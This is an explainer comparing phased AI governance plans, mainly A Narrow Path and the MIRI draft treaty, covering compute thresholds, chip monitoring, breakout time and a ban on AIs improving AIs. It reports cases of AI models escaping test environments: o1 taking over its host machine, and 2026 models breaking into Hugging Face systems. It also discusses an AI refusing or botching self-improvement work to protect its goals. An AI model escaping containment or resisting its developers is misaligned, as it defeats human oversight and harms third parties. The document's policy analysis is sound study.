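# Phased plans to prohibit, limit and monitor AI before any superintelligence is built

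## What a phased plan is

Phased plans for advanced AI are policy proposals in which each step must wait for the one before it. Most begin with prohibitions and limits on the most powerful systems, then move on to monitoring and international institutions. Developing AI that surpasses humans comes last, if at all. The first of the main examples, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, appeared in October 2024. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, followed in March 2025. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The latest example, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a year-by-year story published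 in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters.

All four plans start from the worry that nobody yet knows how to make sure a superintelligence (ASI) would do what people want. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Engineers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model scores well at its task, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that no one can then say with any certainty why the model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This is tolerable in a weak system, because people can find the fault and repair it, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might prevent the repair. Each plan sets out what governments should do first, second and third,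 given that superintelligence might be uncontrollable in this way.

The usual argument for a phased plan is that safety research is unfinished and nobody can say how long it will take, while AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. Something therefore has to hold development back, or the research will come too late to matter. Restraint in one country leaves the others free to carry on, so other countries have to adopt it too, and because rival powers do not trust each other, they need some way to check compliance. There is time to do the science and decide whether to go further only once these measures are in place. People who accept this whole argument can still disagree about the order of the steps. In *A Narrow Path*, countries pass their own prohibitions at once and build the international institutions afterwards, whereas *Plan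 A* starts from a deal between the United States and China.

### The terms

A phase is a period in a plan with its own measures and a goal that must be met before the next period begins. In Phase 0, the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, countries adopt laws and set up institutions strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Once these are in place, the next phase aims for international stability.

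An exit condition is what must be true before a phase may end and its restrictions relax. *Plan A* has a long stop at AI about as capable as the most gifted humans. The exit condition for this stop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a walk-through by a writer who contributed to the scenario, is that people are very certain these systems are fully aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the goals people intend.

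A prohibition forbids a kind of system or activity outright. *A Narrow Path* sets four safety conditions, one of which is that no AI may improve other AIs, according to a critical post by the blogger starship006 (2024). This rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. An AI that could do this research unaided would be a precursor, meaning any capability, system or input that would contribute materially to building superintelligence and that a plan therefore restricts earlier.

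A bound limits how far a permitted activity may go. The MIRI draft lets developers train new models using up to 10^24 arithmetic operations, with official approval required for the larger ones. Bounds and prohibitions overlap, since a ceiling on training also bans everything above it. The practical difference is that governments can move a bound by changing a number. A capability ceiling, an agreed maximum level of AI capability, is also a bound, and in *Plan A* the two powers raise it together in steps.

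Monitoring is continuing observation of chips, training runs, models or research to see whether developers respect the prohibitions and bounds. A national regulator who reads a company's reports is monitoring it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Monitoring becomes verification when it lets parties that do not trust each other confirm that an agreement is holding. For example, American and Chinese auditors inside each other's data centres would be verifying a treaty.

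Two further terms are more confusing because authors use them differently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues use the term the same way. Their main concern is superintelligence, but they want the halt to take hold before anyone has an AGI that could automate AI research. Aguirre finds "human-level" too vague because it does not specify which humans or which tasks. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Generality is the range of tasks a single system can do, not how well it does each one, so a chess program can beat every human and still have almost no generality. A system that lacks one of the three properties is not AGI by Aguirre's definition, however strong it is in the other two, and his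 plan leaves room for such systems, which he calls "Tool AI".

The definitions of superintelligence vary less. The MIRI draft describes it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the definition above says "nearly all". The difference matters little in practice, because the draft's rules are based on amounts of computation and kinds of research, so an inspector would never have to decide whether a given system was superintelligent.

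### Bans, regulation and pauses

Unlike a permanent ban, all four plans leave open some route to more powerful AI. But a plan whose exit condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. The MIRI halt has no set length and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues present it as a way to carry out a public statement from late 2025, whose signatories asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Readers will see that statement as a permanent ban or a delay depending on whether and when they expect such a consensus.

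Ordinary regulation works by continuous adjustment. A medicines or aviation regulator tightens a rule after an accident, loosens another when the evidence allows, and does not need to know where the process will end. Astral Codex Ten objects to regulating AI this way, partly because events may move too fast and partly because regulators who react to things as they come up still need to know what they are aiming for. An advantage of ordinary regulation is that regulators who learn from accidents do not have to predict the future correctly, while a phased plan depends on predicting it at least in outline. But learning from accidents requires that people survive them and keep the power to change course, which proponents of phased plans doubt in the case of superintelligence.

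A phased plan also differs from a pause with a fixed end date. The best-known proposal for such a pause, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, called for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. When a fixed period runs out, the restriction lapses whether or not anyone has used the time well. An exit condition avoids that problem, but it means no one can tell a company or a parliament how long the restriction will last. Dates in phased plans are estimates or targets. In *Plan A* superintelligence arrives in 2040, but Astral Codex Ten remarks that if the AI systems of that time judge that they need until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

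### Training compute

Most of these plans need a quantity that officials can measure before a dangerous system exists. Capability is a poor candidate, because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, and a common approximation gives the total:

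training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, near enough, the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

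6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate covers the main training run but not later stages in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only the parameters used.

For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from later that year, took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures, like the result above, exceed 10^24 FLOP, the limit above which the draft forbids training. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens could stay under that limit only with a model of about 11 billion parameters or fewer. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

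Compute is useful to regulate because anyone who wants to train a model the size of the worked example within a reasonable time has to bring thousands of expensive, specialised chips together in one project. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, assuming it runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the worked example would take a single chip about 500 years and 2,000 chips three months. The draft forbids concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 at roughly half a million dollars in 2025. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

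The chips also come from very few companies. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the handful that can design them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can manufacture them. Aguirre argues that enforcement could therefore work through the existing supply chain, with some of the limits built into the chips themselves. A large data centre is also harder to hide than ideas or software, which are easy to copy. It draws as much electricity as a power station can supply, and its chips have a purchase record.

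A compute cap here means a legal upper limit on the training compute of a single model. The idea is older than the four plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one for the whole world.

Compute is a stand-in for capability, however, and the relation between the two changes. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. A cap on its own therefore only delays stronger models, and the length of the delay depends on how fast methods improve. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their limit by the time an agreement took effect could be much more capable than models trained at that limit today, so they propose restricting research as well as chips.

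### The main plans compared

| Plan | Author | Date | First measures | Condition for moving on | What comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues | October 2024 | National laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years | Prohibitions in force, then a stable international system | Transformative AI under human control |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Accounting of compute, hard caps on training and operation, strict liability, rules in tiers by risk | Enough scientific understanding and governance capacity, and a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole | Possibly, systems more powerful and independent than tools |
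| MIRI draft agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | A halt to large training runs and dangerous research, with tracking of chips | Ability to develop superintelligence safely | Superintelligence, perhaps decades later |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | A US–China agreement, control of chips, audited data centres, a ceiling that rises in steps | Very high certainty that AI of top-human level is aligned | Transfer of some state powers to aligned AI, then superintelligence |

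The four plans are phased to different degrees. Aguirre's measures are more a package than a sequence, although he wants oversight and liability to start immediately while governments work towards international agreements. The MIRI draft has one long halt, which countries enter in stages. In *Plan A*, unlike the other three, AI keeps advancing through much of the plan. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to take development that might happen in a single year on the present course and spread it over many years, "maybe a decade or so". In AI Futures Project's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

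The columns also differ in precision. The opening restrictions can be exact numbers, such as 10^24 FLOP or 16 chips. The conditions for moving to the next phase are mostly judgements, such as whether an institution is stable or a system is aligned, and whoever makes them will be under pressure from people who want the phase to end.

Events in 2026 made the subject more urgent. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*). In August, OpenAI held back its biggest training run to tighten security around a new model, Astra. It later released Astra even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI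 on its own* (2026). Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that the world should probably slow down now (republished by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

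## A Narrow Path: prohibit first, build institutions second, develop last

Andrea Miotti worked out most of the ideas in *A Narrow Path* in three papers in late 2023, a year before it appeared. He founded and directs ControlAI, the organisation behind the plan, which its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) describe as a non-profit concerned with global security risks from advanced AI. The 2023 papers already contain a rough version of the plan's sequence, in which a few countries forbid the most dangerous work, an international body takes over enforcement, and only that body goes on developing advanced AI.

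### Three papers from 2023

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Member countries would forbid all other developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They thought the audits of finished models that some proposals of the time relied on would come too late, because a system's abilities can grow quickly during training. They concluded that someone has to watch the training itself and be able to abort it, and that all such work therefore belongs in one tightly controlled facility.

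The scheme had two thresholds. Developers who reached a lower "Frontier Threshold" would have to report their training runs to a national authority and accept monitoring and regular audits. Training above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Enforcement would begin with the cloud companies that rent out computing power, because they already track the size of their customers' training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expected that number to grow as chips became cheaper, so member states would later have to keep a register of chips and restrict exports to countries outside the agreement.

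The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until they could prove them safe. They would build something more capable only after that, and if the proof failed they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for instance in medicine. General-purpose systems would follow if the earlier ones turned out safe enough.

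Miotti, in *Taking control* (2023), turned the proposal into a programme for the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. He renamed the two limits the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, and added a rule for the band between them: a company could train a model there only after giving regulators evidence that it would be safe. Anthropic had just published a voluntary policy under which it tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if it finds them. Miotti objected that such policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, whereas someone who wants to build a nuclear reactor has to show that the risk is acceptable. His examples of suitable evidence included a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and proof that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Because experts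 do not know how to show that an advanced model is safe, as Miotti admitted, the rule would for some time have worked much like a second prohibition.

His timetable, which no government took up, started in a single country. Its government would cap training compute and build a "kill switch", a direct line to AI companies and data centres that officials could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Officials would run drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The country would then draft a treaty, which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit.

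*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* supplied the legal text. It sets the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and the danger threshold at 10^21, which a single H100 chip would pass in about a month. It also bans AGI and superintelligence outright, for both civilian and military use, however little compute they take. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved. An international agency, to be negotiated later, could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

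Nearly everything in these papers depends on counting arithmetic operations. By 2024 Miotti no longer thought that was enough. He explained why in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from soon after the plan came out. Researchers had found better ways to divide training compute between model size and data, which brought large gains from the same amount of compute. And OpenAI's new model o1 got better answers by computing for longer after each question, which a limit on training compute does not restrict. The new plan therefore keeps the compute limits and adds rules about what AI systems may do or be able to do.

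### Phase 0: four conditions for safety

The laws and institutions of Phase 0 are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti describes superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. In 2024 he thought it might be three to fifteen years away. The 20-year figure is partly intended to make planners check whether each set of measures would last that long.

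*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the plan's main tools as compute-based licences, bans on dangerous capabilities and compulsory safety justifications. Governments would use these tools to enforce four conditions: no AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, be unbounded, or reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

**No AIs improving AIs.** This ban protects all the other limits, because a developer could otherwise start with an AI that complies with them and let it build successors that do not, perhaps faster than any inspector could follow. Companies would have to adopt protocols against the practice and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and courts would settle borderline cases. This condition has drawn the most criticism of the four because AI companies already use their own models in their research.

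**No AIs able to break out.** A system breaks out when it gets past the virtual or physical barriers around where its developers run it. Any limit that depends on those barriers then stops working. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of o1. When a hacking exercise turned out to be broken, the model gained control of the virtual machine hosting it, started a new environment and solved the exercise there. It crossed one barrier but did not leave the server. OpenAI's models went much further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face.

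Under the plan, a company would have to show that it is not deliberately building systems with this ability. If it discovers the ability by accident, it must remove or contain it, and if it can do neither, the system should not exist. Outside inspectors would judge whether a breakout had taken place. Even without a law, companies would have some reason to prevent breakouts, because they do not want to lose control of their own products. But Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a system with free access to everything is also more useful in the short term, which gives companies a commercial reason to allow that access.

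**No unbounded AIs.** An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot say before deployment what it can and cannot do. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before it is built, but AI developers often discover what a model can do months after its release. Some AI systems are already bounded. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman in its field but outputs only protein structures. A model that only looks for cancer in medical images is also bounded.

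Under the safety justification policy, a developer must demonstrate that its system lacks each capability that a government considers dangerous, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The developer chooses the method. It might prove, for example, that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred any from other material. Miotti believes that people could bound the capabilities of even general-purpose systems in this way, though nobody has yet. If that is right, strict enforcement would probably keep today's general-purpose chatbots off the market until someone worked out how. This condition also matters for the others, because a developer who does not know what a system can do cannot rule out that it can escape or improve other AIs.

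**A limit on general intelligence.** An AI with the general competence of a human could do AI research as well as a human, and much faster, so Miotti regards that level as the point where the danger begins. Since nobody can measure general intelligence directly, the plan mainly limits compute, through a licensing regime. To catch systems that become more capable without using more compute, governments would also compare AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks. They would treat a system that outperformed the workers as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute had gone into it.

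The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre. This gives officials something like the "breakout time" of nuclear arms control, which is how long a cheat would need to get from permitted equipment to a forbidden result:

breakout time = compute needed for the forbidden model ÷ speed of the data centre

For example, a data centre with about 250 H100 chips can sustain roughly 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take it about four months, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about 32 years. If better methods cut the compute needed for the larger model by a factor of ten, that run would take only about three years, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit. An owner could also link several data centres. Miotti responds that slow connections between distant sites make such training inefficient, and he relies on monitoring and sanctions to deter any remaining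 attempts.

### Phase 1: institutions that hold

Phase 1 addresses the danger that rivalry between countries will undo these laws. A country that has restricted its own companies will begin to question those limits if others rush ahead. *A Narrow Path* therefore aims in this phase for an international oversight system that neither rival states nor rogue developers can bring down.

Miotti named two new bodies in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. One of them, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. It would track stocks of computing power and check that each member has a licensing regime and enforces the four conditions. Members would also monitor each other. At first, this could mean sending inspectors to data centres. Later, chips might have built-in mechanisms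 that report how much computing a training run has used and whether its owner still has a valid licence. Miotti does not want governments to wait for such chips, because he thinks the political decision is the hard part and technical solutions will follow from it.

The other body is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. It would be a joint laboratory with security at the level of a national defence project, and its staff could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. GUARD would share results with member countries once it had proved them safe. This would give governments a reason to join, since a country that gave up its own race towards powerful AI would get a share of what the joint laboratory produced. Ambitious states and scientists would also have a legal way to pursue advanced research.

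Phase 1 also aims for non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous systems from spreading to more countries and people. This would restrict companies that publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. The usual objection is that global controls on AI lead to global surveillance. Miotti replies that the spread of dangerous models would lead there faster. If anyone can run a dangerous model at home, the state has to watch every home, whereas today it could watch a small number of large data centres. This argument holds only while dangerous models need large data centres, and every improvement in methods shortens that time.

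The plan offers less on enforcement against a major power that refuses to take part. Miotti proposes sanctions for countries that break the rules and benefits for those that follow them. He sees war as the alternative to cooperation, and he wants governments to try cooperation first because a nuclear power is very hard to coerce.

### Phase 2: a science of intelligence, then powerful AI

In Phase 2, humanity develops transformative AI under human control. The term refers to AI that could bring very large gains in economic growth and science. Miotti stresses that he does not mean superintelligence, which Phase 0 prohibits, so even the last phase does not include building it.

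The work starts with measurement. Miotti compares the present understanding of intelligence to that of heat before thermometers, when people could feel that hot water differed from cold but could not measure by how much. AI developers know from experience that more compute produces a more capable model, but they cannot calculate beforehand at what point it will write software as well as a professional or persuade people as well as a skilled speaker. He argues that the usual benchmarks do not help much because they mostly rank AI systems against each other, and developers soon train their models to score well on them. He would rather have economists and scientists test AI systems and people on the same real tasks, record where each fails, and build a general theory from the results.

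A mature theory would let engineers treat intelligence as they treat the load on a bridge. They could calculate how much intelligence would let a system overpower people, set the legal limit well below that point, and use any system below the limit. They could also design systems whose abilities they know in advance, which the plan calls "safe-by-design" engineering.

### Why the phases come in this order

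The main reason to prohibit first is time, since Miotti expects treaties, inspectorates and new sciences each to take many years. National laws are the quickest measure because a parliament can pass them without anyone else's consent. They also support the international bodies, since the Safety Commission's job is to check that members enforce their own licensing regimes, and it would have little to check in a country without one.

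Phase 2 depends on Phase 1 because of competition. In Phase 2, researchers would have to be willing to stop when they cannot show that the next system is safe. A company or country in a race has much to lose by stopping, because a rival may overtake it. It has much less to lose if a stable agreement binds its rivals too. Hausenloy and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, arguing that safer designs are likely to be slower to build and less capable at first, so unsafe ones win in a competitive market.

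The phases overlap more than one would expect from their numbering. To enforce Phase 0's bans on unbounded and superhuman general AI, officials need to know what a system can do before anyone deploys it, but Phase 2 is supposed to produce that knowledge. Miotti wants governments to start work on the measurements straight away. Until they are ready, regulators have to rely on compute and the comparison with remote workers. The early prohibitions will therefore be cruder than the plan's logic requires, and regulators will sometimes ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Someone who believes that superintelligence is close may accept these errors in order to act in time, while someone who believes it is far off has a reason to do more of the science before passing the laws.

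Similarly, if GUARD, the international laboratory, starts advanced research in Phase 1, some development of powerful AI will begin before the science of intelligence exists. Development would then come last for private companies but somewhat earlier for GUARD.

### Can a law stop AIs from improving AIs?

In October 2024, within days of the plan's publication, a critic objected to the ban on AIs that improve AIs. He argued that nobody can draw a workable line between major and minor help from an AI, and that any rule strict enough to matter would be too unpopular to pass. He also doubted that the ban would prevent many disasters that the plan's other conditions would not. He preferred a less burdensome plan that kept those conditions and relied more on reacting to danger as it appeared.

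The plan's authors replied that they had already narrowed the ban with a new term. A "found system" is an AI that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, in contrast to software that a person writes. Miotti thinks that such systems are the dangerous ones because their makers do not understand them. The ban covers only found systems that improve other found systems, which leaves nearly all ordinary software alone. The examples that he discussed with the Future of Life Institute show how it would apply:

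| Activity | Under the ban |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives considerable help in developing GPT-5 | Forbidden |
| A researcher improves an AI by her own work | Allowed |
| A handwritten program optimises other handwritten code | Allowed |
| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Allowed |
| An AI transcribes a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
| A researcher at an AI company uses code from a language model to improve the company's systems | A borderline case, for courts to decide |

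The critic then pointed out that ChatGPT is a found system, as is nearly every other useful AI today, which seems right. The definition protects people who write conventional software, but they would not have objected anyway. The original complaint was about the amount of help, which the definition does not measure. One found system contributes to another both when a language model corrects a typo in a training program and when it designs a new training method by itself. To tell these cases apart, A Narrow Path has to rely on words such as "considerably" and on the courts.

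The last row of the table has become the most important. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their current models to speed up the engineers building the next ones. AI companies have since come to rely on this help much more. A strict ban in 2024 would have taken away a convenient tool, but now it would force them to reorganise most of their research. This reliance makes the ban harder to pass, and it also means that the practice the ban addresses is no longer speculative.

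Frequent use of AI in research is still different from recursive self-improvement. A simple sum shows where the difference lies. Suppose that an AI's help produces a gain of 1 unit in the next model, and that the improved model then helps to produce a further gain r times as large, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and their total approaches 2. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit and the loop sustains itself, at least until something else runs out, such as chips. An AI could write most of a company's code while r stayed well below 1, because people may still have to choose the experiments and wait for computing power to run them. So how much of a company's code its AI writes is not enough by itself to establish that a self-sustaining loop has begun.

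The two sides disagree about whether anyone would notice r rising in time. If it climbs slowly, governments could require companies to report how much research they delegate to AI, and intervene when the reports become worrying. This would be much less burdensome than a ban, and it would put monitoring before prohibition. If r can pass 1 within a few months, inside a company with strong reasons to keep quiet, a government that waits for reports will probably act too late. Miotti assumes the fast case. He argues that once AIs improve AIs at machine speed, people will have very little chance of keeping up with what is happening.

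Even a good definition would be hard to enforce, because the evidence is inside the companies. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a new training method may come out of many small experiments, and nobody outside can tell whether a person or a model thought of it. A ban on AIs that improve AIs therefore needs officials inside the companies, with access to records of how the research was done and to staff who are willing to talk. The plan's compute rules do not provide for such officials or give them this access.

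Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because the AI might have reason to avoid it. People fear a more capable AI because its goals may conflict with theirs and they may be unable to stop it. An AI that is able to build a stronger successor faces the same risk unless it can make sure that the successor shares its goals. Salib concludes that regulators should pay more attention to the other risks of AI.

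If Salib is right, an AI is somewhat less likely to secretly upgrade itself. But Miotti's clearest example of what he wants to prevent is a company using GPT-4 to build GPT-5, where the company makes the decision. An AI with no strong goals of its own would do the work because it would have nothing to protect. One with such goals might refuse or do the work badly, which would slow the loop down, but its developers would then have an AI that disobeys them to preserve itself. The argument also stops applying once an AI has worked out how to pass its goals on reliably. Salib's argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer self-directed loops, but only a weak reason to drop the ban.

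### The exempt laboratory

The other much-disputed feature goes back to the 2023 papers. In Miotti's version, everyone must obey the compute cap except MAGIC, the laboratory that enforces it. MAGIC would also set and revise the cap, and its researchers would help world leaders judge whether the evidence allowed them to go further. This gives one organisation a strong interest in deciding that its own work is safe. *A Narrow Path* improves on this by dividing the roles between the Safety Commission, which monitors, and GUARD, which does research. One body can then in principle inspect the other, though the same governments would back both.

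A more basic objection is that an international laboratory knows no more about controlling a superintelligence than a private one does. If the danger comes from the system itself, it makes little difference who runs the laboratory. The exemption does remove the race, and with it the pressure to take risks. MAGIC's researchers were supposed to stop whenever they could not prove a model safe, and nobody else could legally overtake them if they did. How much this helps depends on whether they would stop. Scientists who have spent years on a project have their own reasons to continue, and governments that have paid for it will expect results.

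Hausenloy and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their own proposal. A single laboratory may do safety research more slowly than many competing groups with different ideas. They considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but more sites are harder to secure. They also worried that the laboratory might find a safer design that reaches the same capability with a much smaller model. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and produce something far more powerful than the cap was meant to allow. Because its safety research could weaken the prohibition in this way, the laboratory would have to vet its results before sharing them, even with member states.

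That secrecy makes the bargain less attractive to the countries that have to accept it. A Future of Life Institute interviewer asked how a country like Nigeria could be sure of receiving the benefits, when almost any advance in AI can be used for good or harm. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even if people learned to control AI fully. A more powerful AlphaFold could help someone design a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to member governments and withhold others. A country outside the small group that runs the laboratory would then give up its own research in return for whatever the others decided to share. It might reasonably suspect that the richest members would keep the most valuable results.

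GUARD needs an exemption from the cap only if the science of intelligence requires powerful models. If researchers can learn what they need from systems below the cap, GUARD's members could make it an ordinary research institute with open publications. But if the important properties appear only in larger models, a cap without an exemption would prevent the research that is supposed to end the need for the cap. Miotti's plan accepts the risks of an exempt laboratory in case the second possibility is true.

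## The MIRI draft agreement: a halt entered in stages

The MIRI draft agreement has no equivalent of GUARD. While the halt lasts, no laboratory anywhere may train a model above the limit, although officials can grant exceptions for uses they consider safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars. *A Narrow Path* asks countries to pass their own laws at once, whereas Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. They therefore drafted an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries join later.

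The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate the inspectors, keep the chip registers and adjust the technical limits, and either country could veto its decisions. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 countries that settled most questions by majority vote. The later design gives other countries much less say, but the United States and China are more likely to accept a body that cannot outvote them.

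### The limits on training and chips

The text of the agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits therefore do nearly all the work. Set against known models, they look like this:

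| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Up to about a week on 16 H100 chips | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Up to about two years on 16 H100 chips | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| About 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | Forbidden |
| About 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | Forbidden |
| About 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | Forbidden |
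| Above 10^25 | About 30 models by 2025, of which GPT-4 was the first | Forbidden |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' rated speed. Under the slower 16-bit assumption used earlier, the same 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the training limit below the amount used for the best models of 2025. They admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also want a margin for improvements in methods.

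The ban covers only new training. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them, including DeepSeek-R1. Governments cannot recall all the copies, so the agreement would let people go on running R1 but bar anyone from training another model of that size. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which means further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could spend almost another 10^24 FLOP on making R1 stronger.

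A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the compute in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The earlier version let a developer go ahead if the agency had not answered within 30 days. The run could use only techniques on an official whitelist, partly because an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities.

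Under the rule that clusters above 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities, large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a shared building, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Very few individuals own 16 H100s. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule is more likely to affect universities than hobbyists.

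Inspectors in these facilities would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do work). One method relies on the cables between chips. With the techniques of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so chips with only slow connections can run models but are nearly useless for training large ones. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

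### Restrictions on research

The agreement also restricts research, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same compute. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and ways to spread training over many small sites. They also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips, since a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

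Officials would divide restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models.

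This is probably the weakest part of the agreement. A large secret project would need many chips and people, so intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. But a few researchers trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would leave very little trace, as Scher and colleagues concede. The boundary is also hard to draw, as it was for the ban on AIs improving AIs. A technique invented for reading medical scans may turn out to improve general-purpose models. Under the draft, a standing office would rule on such cases and could redraw the boundary, so researchers could not tell from the text alone whether their work was legal.

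### Inspections and the use of force

Countries might also hide whole facilities. A party with credible information about a suspicious site can ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site while the inspectors wait. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

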